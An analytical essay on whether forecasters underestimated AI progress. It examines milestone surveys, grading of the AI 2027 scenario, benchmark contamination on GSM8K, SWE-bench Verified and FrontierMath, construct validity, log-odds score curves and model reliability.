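AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about such milestones since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its latest large survey, whose respondents had all published at leading conferences or journals in the field. Todd reports that in December 2024 their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

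In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. That month it also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

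A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof while working with the company's model Claude. Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had also just announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result than OpenAI's.

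Other groups expected AI to solve a Millennium problem sooner than the surveyed researchers did, but their forecasts were still far too cautious. The third row of the table comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem | median of about 2054 |
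| Typical LEAP expert | AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | 60% |
| 17 Metaculus users | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | median of December 2035 |
| Todd | AI solves one by December 2027 | 7% |

The wording of these questions explains some of the forecasters' caution. Journals can take years to publish a long proof, and the Riemann proof may not satisfy the Metaculus rule because Alpöge worked with Claude. But no plausible publication delay explains a forecast of 2054.

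Distrusting benchmarks did not guarantee an accurate forecast either. LEAP panellists who thought a solution unlikely argued that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They expected a gap between doing well on tests and making discoveries. This is a respectable version of the critics' case, but it was wrong about mathematics. A few people did predict this kind of progress. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

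Mathematics suits AI because computers can check proofs and developers can train systems using those checks. The 2026 results therefore don't show that forecasters underestimated AI at work where success is harder to verify, such as running a business. The count of solved problems also leaves out failed attempts, so it shows what AI can achieve at its best but is weak evidence of how reliably it does so. However, FrontierMath is meant to measure mathematical ability, and forecasts were too low for both the benchmark score and the ability itself.

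### How much the researchers' dates mean

There is some reason to doubt that the surveyed researchers had settled views. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compares the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, with a repeat in 2022. Both asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, most described in ordinary terms, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay.

The 2016 researchers' forecasts looked unbiased. By Alexander's grading, AI reached six milestones earlier than their median dates and missed or was late for another six. The 2022 forecasts looked much worse, with nine milestones reached early, eight of them before the start of the researchers' 90% ranges, and none late. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023. But some of the early ones were bad misses. The researchers expected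 AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed, although the median forecasts for them were four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose an interval that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of the current year. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept the same interval, and not at all if they had kept the same date. Answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task better than people in 45 years, but when asked about automating every occupation, they said 122 years.

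The researchers had become much more optimistic about mathematics. They moved their forecast for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal from 2066 to 2037, and their forecast for AI matching the best students in the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027. The new forecast for theorems was still about a decade too late.

If Alexander is right, the 2054 median partly reflects how hard a Millennium problem sounds, so it is weaker evidence of a considered belief about AI. Someone who hasn't thought much about a technology can still underestimate it, though. The LEAP panel is a better guide to considered opinion because its members gave written reasons. Its typical member was also too cautious.

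### Forecasters who expected too much

The clearest overestimate of AI progress comes from people who expected superhuman systems within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding by early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the following year. Two members of the team, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, later graded it.

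In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a pace of progress for each measure. If the scenario had something happening after ten months and it took twenty, the pace was 50%. In February they estimated the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they added that newer data suggested about 75%. Averaging the predictions individually instead of by category gave 75% even in February, though they considered that a worse guide.

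The individual results don't follow the pattern critics would expect.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The benchmark score was the furthest behind the forecast. It rose only 2.5 points from 72%, while the scenario had it rising 13. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. If test scores were improving much faster than usefulness, a forecast that was too optimistic overall should have come closest on the scores.

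By August, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method. It no longer graded the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so some of the apparent improvement since February may come from the change of method. The largest error was in the forecast of public attention, for which the chosen opinion survey showed no progress. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was also well behind the forecast, but mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its initial size.

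A pace below 100% does not mean that the team overestimated progress by the same amount. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030. When a forecast allows a small chance of very long delays, the most likely date comes before the median, so a scenario built on the most likely date will usually seem too fast.

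Newer evidence may also change the assessment of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is close to right, some of the people most often accused of exaggerating AI progress have also underestimated it. But the estimate is rough, since METR would not be surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and it concerns a single company.

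## Leaked questions and fresh tests

There is plenty of evidence that benchmark questions end up in the data developers use to train AI models, but it is much harder to tell how much these leaks raise scores. Leaks would have to account for misses of up to nearly 40 points to excuse the forecasters.

### How questions leak

Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the web, where most benchmarks and many of their answers also appear. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions can enter the training data. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and worked solutions that restate the problems. Developers may also fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, using questions much like those on the test. Some train on the test itself to rank higher on a leaderboard. Restricting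 access to the benchmark's files only partly helps, because a model can still pick up the questions by learning from another model's output, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

Verbatim copies are the easiest to find. Developers commonly search their training data for long runs of words that match a benchmark and delete the matches. This misses paraphrases and translations, though software that compares the meaning of passages can catch some of them. Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they look for traces in a model's behaviour. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reviews methods that check whether a model assigns suspiciously high probability to a test's exact text or to the published order of its questions. Many of these methods need probabilities that companies don't reveal, and later training can hide the signs.

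Another method is to remove a part of a question that can't be worked out from the rest and have the model fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the missing parts correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that recent models have memorised some public test material, but it doesn't show how many extra questions they answer correctly as a result.

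Published solutions are a particular problem for tests of software repair, because the original fixes are usually public. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checks in two steps whether a model may have seen a fix in training. It first gives the model the beginnings of distinctive snippets from a software project and counts how often the model reproduces the rest exactly. If the model does so more often than expected by chance, the project was probably in its training data. It then checks whether the fix for a given bug was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

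If a model was trained on tasks nearly identical to those in a test, searching its training data for matching text may turn up nothing. The best check is to write a new test of the same difficulty and see whether the model's score falls.

### How much a leak helps

Training a model on a test question doesn't always improve its score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies scores rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the leak.

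These models were tiny by current standards and could solve almost no MATH problems without the leak, so they could only solve the leaked problems from memory. A larger model might learn something more general from a leaked solution.

Singh's experiment used larger models and 2,048 invented programming tasks. Each task had four options, and the correct one depended on an arbitrary fact that was not in the question. Singh trained one copy of each model on the facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, then compared their answers to the same questions. Training on the relevant fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points.

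Rewording the questions barely reduced this gain but eliminated the gain in the MATH experiment. This is probably because Schaeffer's models had memorised long solutions word for word, while Singh's had learned a single fact that was just as useful after the rewording. Rewording an old test is therefore not a reliable way to remove the effect of a leak. Singh's figures also vary too much between models and tasks to be used as a standard correction for other benchmarks.

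### Two remakes of a school maths test

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style without help from language models. The researchers matched the two tests on the estimated number of steps needed to solve each problem and the size of the answers.

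They also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both tests.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families had a gap, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models had little or none. Even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower, solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the leaked questions away from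 that model alone.

Leaks were probably not the only cause of the gaps. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps showed little sign of having memorised the test. It had been trained using a system that graded each step of a solution, which may have passed on information about the correct reasoning. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but almost no gap.

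*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used a method that took less work. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Other versions were longer or included an irrelevant remark. In one question with such a remark, a boy picks kiwis, five of which are smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. The table shows the scores of six of the 25 models, as the percentage of questions each answered correctly.

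| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses longer | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in a question is the fairest check for leaks because it leaves the reasoning unchanged. The smaller models scored up to 8 points lower on the altered questions, while GPT-4o scored almost the same. Even these drops are uncertain, because the altered questions had slightly more three-digit answers, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

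The large drops in the last column reflect real failures, but they are poor evidence of contamination, because the irrelevant remark might also mislead a model that had never seen GSM8K. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, did much better than GPT-4o on both these questions and the longer ones.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified provides the fullest evidence on contamination in a benchmark whose scores forecasters predicted. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the collection in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and discarded those they considered unfair.

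A model could also cheat by looking up the fix during the test. Epoch AI writes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it prevents this by cutting off network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the fix. Neither measure helps if the model saw the fix in training.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a task's ID number. The examples show that all three models had seen test material, but not how many of the 500 tasks they had memorised.

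OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 tasks, or 59.4%. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. One test failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description. Another task's tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

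Faulty tests lower scores, and leaked questions raise them. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a system without it could score at most about 84%. The record was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it had to add an option that was not clearly specified in the description, and in its written reasoning it recalled roughly which software version had introduced that option.

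Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. If GPT-5.2 passed all of them only because of leaks, the leaks raised its score on these tests by at least that much. But some of its solutions might also have passed fair tests, and in those cases the leak restored points that a faulty test would have taken away.

Wu and colleagues made a broader estimate by removing every task whose fix was probably in a model's training data. This left 149 to 174 of the 500 tasks for each of the ten best entries on the leaderboard as of October 2025. Those entries, most of them built on Claude 4 models or GPT-5, scored 70–79% on the full test and 4 to 8 points lower on the remaining tasks.

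Part of that drop occurred because the remaining tasks were harder on average. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full test but 14% of the remaining tasks. If each difficulty level keeps its weight from the full test, the drop shrinks to 1 to 5 points. On the one-to-four-hour tasks alone, the drop was 7 to 11 points, which may mean that models rely more on memory on hard tasks. But only 21 to 25 of those tasks remained, so each one counted for 4 or 5 points.

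These figures could be too low, because the training data may have included fixes for supposedly clean tasks in older copies of the code, or descriptions of them in release notes. More reassuringly, removing the suspect tasks cut scores by 42.5% of their value for models from 2023, but by only 5.2% for those from 2025. Better models seem to rely less on leaked answers, as on GSM1k.

The forecasters' median forecast for this benchmark at the end of 2025 was 88%, which was too high. Correcting the score for contamination would make their error larger. Faulty tests are a better excuse than contamination, because they limited scores to roughly 84%.

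### Who has seen FrontierMath

Leaks matter more for FrontierMath, where the typical expert on the LEAP panel was far too cautious. OpenAI commissioned and owns the core of the benchmark, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

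FrontierMath's problems are divided into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest, so scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had can be compared with scores on the others.

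| Problems | GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the solutions | GPT-5.4 Pro, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The difference in Tiers 1–3 is what a leak would produce, but Tier 4 shows the opposite. Neither difference is statistically significant. If 42% is the model's true score on Tiers 1–3, leaks added 8 points to its overall score of 50%. With only 53 held-out problems, the comparison can't rule out a gap of about 25 points between the two groups, or a small gap in the other direction. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on unseen problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were held out.

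Suppose the 94% record of September 2026 refers to Tiers 1–3, and an OpenAI model set it after memorising every solution the company had. If Epoch AI still holds out the same share of problems, those solutions would bring the score to only 82%. To reach 94%, the model would also have to solve about two-thirds of the held-out problems, well above the 55% that the typical LEAP expert expected by the end of 2027. But the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 are not completely secret, because OpenAI has the questions and could have worked out answers. If another company's model set the record, OpenAI's access does not explain it.

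FrontierMath also had many faulty problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had earlier treated 10% as a conservative estimate of the error rate. A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, so some of the later rise may come from fixes to the benchmark rather than better systems. If so, the 19% that LEAP's panellists saw understated AI's mathematical ability.

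A model may also find a published shortcut while taking the test, since FrontierMath's rules allow web searches. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Looking up a paper is closer to ordinary research than to a leak, but it means the problem was easier than its author intended.

### New competitions

Contests are a cleaner test because their organisers keep the problems secret until the day of the contest. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems, and several got perfect scores in 2026. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university students, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported that year.

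Memorised answers can't explain these results, and the 2025 Olympiad result badly surprised forecasters. Results on open mathematical problems, which have no known answers to leak, also suggest that forecasters underestimated AI capability.

New Olympiad problems can still resemble old ones because they draw on a familiar stock of techniques, and developers can train systems on decades of past problems. Each contest also has only six or 12 problems, so one lucky idea can change the score a lot. The results show that AI can solve difficult new problems of a familiar kind, but not how far that skill extends.

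### How many points leaks can explain

For leading systems, the best estimates of how much leaks raise scores run from about zero on GSM8K to about 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. A fairly generous allowance of 10 points would explain nearly all of the 10-point miss on MMLU in 2022 and half of the 20-point miss on Cybench, but only about a quarter of the misses of nearly 40 points on MATH and FrontierMath. These shares would be smaller if forecasters had already expected leaks to inflate scores.

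The allowance may be too small for MATH, since most of these estimates come from other tests and later models. Zhang and colleagues cite Srivastava and colleagues, who changed the numbers in MATH problems and found signs of substantial contamination even in leading models. If leaks inflated Minerva's 2022 MATH score of 50.3% as much as they seem to have inflated the 2023 scores on SWE-bench Verified, removing 42.5% of that score would leave about 29%, more than twice the 13% that forecasters expected.

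## What a test score measures

A score records how a system did on particular tasks under particular marking rules, but people use it to judge something wider, such as skill at mathematics. Even when no question has leaked, that judgement can be wrong if the tasks are a poor sample of the skill. It can also be wrong because percentage points are a poor measure of how much a system has improved.

### Construct validity

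Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s for tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by separating what a benchmark is supposed to measure from the task and the marking rule. GSM8K, a school maths test, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems, and the marking rule is that the final answer must exactly match the key. A high score shows that a system can do the task, but it is evidence about reasoning only if the task calls for reasoning and covers a fair range of it.

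In 2021, the year of the first Hypermind forecasts, Raji, Bender and colleagues objected in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers treated a few influential tests as milestones on the way to flexible, general AI. They were criticizing the claim that these tests measure general ability, and a test that fails to do that can still be a fair measure of something narrower.

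Bean and colleagues looked for such weaknesses. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Marked at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
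| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever tasks were easy to get, such as old exam questions. The review's example is the AIME, an American maths contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

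These figures are weaker evidence against the benchmarks than they seem. A test can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The sample also leaves out tests that companies release themselves, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified. Poor design can also lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, and a model that can do the underlying task may still get the format wrong.

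A test's validity depends on the claim its scores are used to support as well as on the test itself. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school maths and have doubts only when people use the result as evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, a high score on FrontierMath is much better evidence of skill at hard problems with definite answers than of general intelligence.

Even a narrow claim based on a test score can depend on whether the questions contain irrelevant details. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 38 models answered graduate economics problems, some of which contained an irrelevant detail. When the models gave answers without explanations, they got 55.2% of the ordinary versions right and 43.6% of the versions with the irrelevant detail. Requests at work often include such details, so scores on questions without them may overstate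 how well a model would handle those requests.

### Why tests favour checkable tasks

Developers want to run a benchmark on every new model, often many times, so they need tasks that software can mark quickly and cheaply. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that many evaluators choose HumanEval over SWE-bench, a more meaningful coding test, because SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run. Reiter adds that even SWE-bench covers only limited aspects of software development.

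Low expectations of AI also shaped the early tests. In 2016, language model researchers tended not to think the models could do economically useful work, so they had little reason to pay for tests that resembled it. Cheap, simple substitutes seemed good enough. If this is right, many benchmarks are narrow partly because of the same underestimation that the forecasts are supposed to reveal.

Test questions usually include all the information a system needs to answer them, but ordinary work often doesn't. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) looks at why AI had not taken over a task as short as writing an email. A reply to an email about a possible job depends on whether the person who received it is interested and when they are free, and a follow-up on a project depends on what the two people have already said about it. A model could write excellent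 emails from a full brief and still be little use to someone who had no time to write the brief.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarises a study that compared tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) with the activities in human jobs. The broadest test, GDPval, covered 47.8% of these activities, and all the tests together covered 56.5%.

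Software that can mark a test can also mark practice problems, so a developer can have a model attempt thousands of them and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Researchers also keep the techniques that raise scores on popular tests. Bean and colleagues warn that this gradually fits new methods to those tests, even if nobody trains on the questions. Precise instructions also help during the task itself. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* notes that some software tasks that may take people weeks seem to be within AI's reach, and that these tasks suit systems that improve their answers step by step.

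Gains on a benchmark may extend to other tasks, but a model may not have improved as much at work that is hard to grade. Forecasting contests have mostly used tasks with checkable answers, so the number of benchmarks beaten early is weak evidence about whether forecasters underestimated AI capability at work that is harder to check.

Companies also select which results to report when they announce a model. Baack and colleagues (2026) describe the results in company press releases and blogs as a curated subset that highlights a model's strengths. This is a smaller problem for forecasting contests, because the organisers choose the benchmark before anyone knows the result.

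### A large miss with steady progress

Forecasters can also miss badly on a clean, well-designed test. Suppose all the problems on a test are equally difficult, and a system's expected score follows a formula that psychologists use for exams:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The difference between ability and difficulty is then in units of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a system that solves half the problems has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0.

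The system in the table starts with a score of 2%. Each year it gains 1.5 units of ability, which multiplies its odds of answering a question correctly by about 4.5. The straight-line forecast uses only the scores from years 0 and 1.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Straight-line forecast | Score with one unit of test-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | −2.4 | 8% | 8% | 20% |
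| 2 | −0.9 | 29% | 15% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 65% | 21% | 83% |

The forecast for year 3 is 44 points too low because a fixed gain in ability adds few points near the bottom of the scale and many near the middle. The test problems had not leaked, the system would do equally well on new problems, and its ability rose at the same pace every year.

This forecaster may have been right that ability would keep rising at the same pace and only drawn the wrong curve for the score. But if they believed the system would still fail four out of five such problems, they underestimated what it could do, even if the shape of the curve explains why.

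The last column adds one unit of test-specific gain, perhaps from training that closely imitates the test. In year 2 this raises the score by 24 points, from 29% to 53%. The same unit adds only 3 points in year 0, and it would add 9 points to a score of 85%. Estimates of score inflation in percentage points therefore don't transfer directly from one test to another. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the suspect tasks cut the leading systems' scores by up to 8 points. A fall from 75% to 67% is about 0.4 units, and an equal shift would lower a score of 50% to 40%. An allowance of 10 points for leaks is therefore still reasonable for scores near 50%, if the leaks were no more serious than on SWE-bench Verified.

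Misreading the curve can't fully explain the real misses. On MATH, the forecasters expected the record to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022, a gain of 0.7 units of log-odds, but it rose by 2.6. When the LEAP panel began forecasting, the FrontierMath record had risen from 2% to 19% in about a year, a gain of 2.4 units. The typical expert's median of 55% for the end of 2027 allowed for only another 1.7 units in roughly two years. Extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast above 90%. The experts seem to have expected progress to slow sharply, which fits the doubts about current AI designs that some gave as reasons.

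These conversions are rough. Small errors in a score near 2% change the log-odds considerably, and real tests mix easy and hard problems.

### No fixed unit of capability

The formula makes progress in the example look steady, but someone could choose another formula. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale, which is a scale where each step represents the same amount everywhere. Temperature has one, because the rise from 1°C to 2°C equals the rise from 2°C to 3°C. A person who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than a person who scores four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

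Lewis distinguishes two relationships, one between the score and what the test measures, and one between what the test measures and the ability people care about. If both relationships are positive but imprecise, a higher score is still evidence of a better system. To infer how much better the system is, both relationships must be almost exact.

The first step depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve. Lewis points out that the paper behind Epoch AI's index of benchmark results fitted the scores with both the S-shaped curve above and a straight line cut off at both ends. The two fitted about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. In the worked example, the S-shaped curve implies that ability rose by equal amounts each year. The straight line implies yearly gains in the ratio of about 6 to 21 to 36, which would mean progress was accelerating. The scores alone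 don't show which is right.

Tests also differ in steepness, or how much a given improvement in a system raises its score. A test can be steep because its problems cover a narrow range of difficulty. On a test twice as steep as the one in the example, the same system would go from 2% to 29% in one year and to 89% in two. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of the new tests involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. Part of the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024 may therefore come from changes in the tests, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

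The experts' 39-point error was in forecasting a score. If Lewis is right, nobody can say that they underestimated AI's mathematical ability by 39 points, or that this ability grew three times as fast as they expected. Nor can critics say that inflation accounts for half of an apparent gain in ability.

Lewis's argument does much less to undermine comparisons of dates. The median LEAP expert forecast a FrontierMath score for the end of 2030, and AI passed it more than four years early. Rescaling the scores doesn't change that, as long as a higher score still means a better system. Nor does it change probabilities, such as the low one that superforecasters gave to the score reached on MATH. The argument is therefore compatible with the claim that forecasters underestimated capability, but it rules out most claims about the size of the error, except those expressed in years or probabilities.

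One answer to Lewis is to define capability as the percentage of new problems of the same kind that a system would solve. That percentage has equal units, since a rise from 50% to 65% always means 15 more problems solved in every hundred. Lewis would accept the units but object that the percentage measures the wrong thing, because people want to know how good a system is at mathematics, and some problems matter far more than others.

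Lewis recommends arguing about specific outcomes where possible and thinks economic indicators may be the least bad summary. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* suggests tracking important milestones and comparing sample outputs from different models side by side. Forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem are already about a specific outcome, and most of those were also too cautious.

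### Consistency on easy questions

An average score also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same problems every time. A system that scores 80% might always solve the same four-fifths of the problems and never the rest, or it might solve each problem on four tries out of five. In the second case, it can solve every problem on the test, but not reliably.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and 18 models answered them repeatedly.

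The five best models answered correctly on a single try 96% to 98% of the time. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four tries. By that measure, the same five models passed 86% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. But they could find the right answers within four tries in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

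If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did so much more often, so their errors must have clustered in certain families of questions. They are prone to error on some everyday questions but almost always right on many others.

The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how reliably these models answer easy questions in general. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the questions include an image. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% that involved position, direction or path and 23% that involved counting objects.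 Longer reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text.

The gap between what a model could do at least once in several tries and what it did every time ranged from 80 points for the least consistent model to under 8 for the most consistent. These results don't suggest that reliability stands still while peak ability rises. But they compare models at one time, so they can't show how quickly reliability has improved over the years.

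Reliability matters most when a system works through many steps without supervision. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and one error ruins the result, a 20-step job succeeds only 54% of the time. A forecaster could underestimate a benchmark score and still be right that AI was not ready to do such a job alone. But consistency does not guarantee correctness. In the economics experiment, the irrelevant detail lowered accuracy by almost 12 points but barely affected how consistently the models answered.

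### Scores that rise together

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the faults of any one test matter little, because scores on many different tests rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the pattern to expect if MATH, FrontierMath and other maths tests measure the same ability. Models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on these tests should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else, which is called discriminant validity.

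Agreement between tests is good evidence against some of the critics' explanations. Neither a leaked answer key for one test nor training that helped only with that test's format would raise scores on 20 others. Lewis accepts that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, much as people do on intelligence tests. Epoch AI relies on this pattern to summarise many benchmarks in a single index.

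But scores can also rise together because the tests share a flaw. Most of them use short, fully specified tasks that software can mark, and developers train models for this kind of task. A model that improved only at such tasks would still improve on nearly every benchmark. More benchmarks of the same kind would make the correlation look more impressive, but they wouldn't make it better evidence of how well models do other work.

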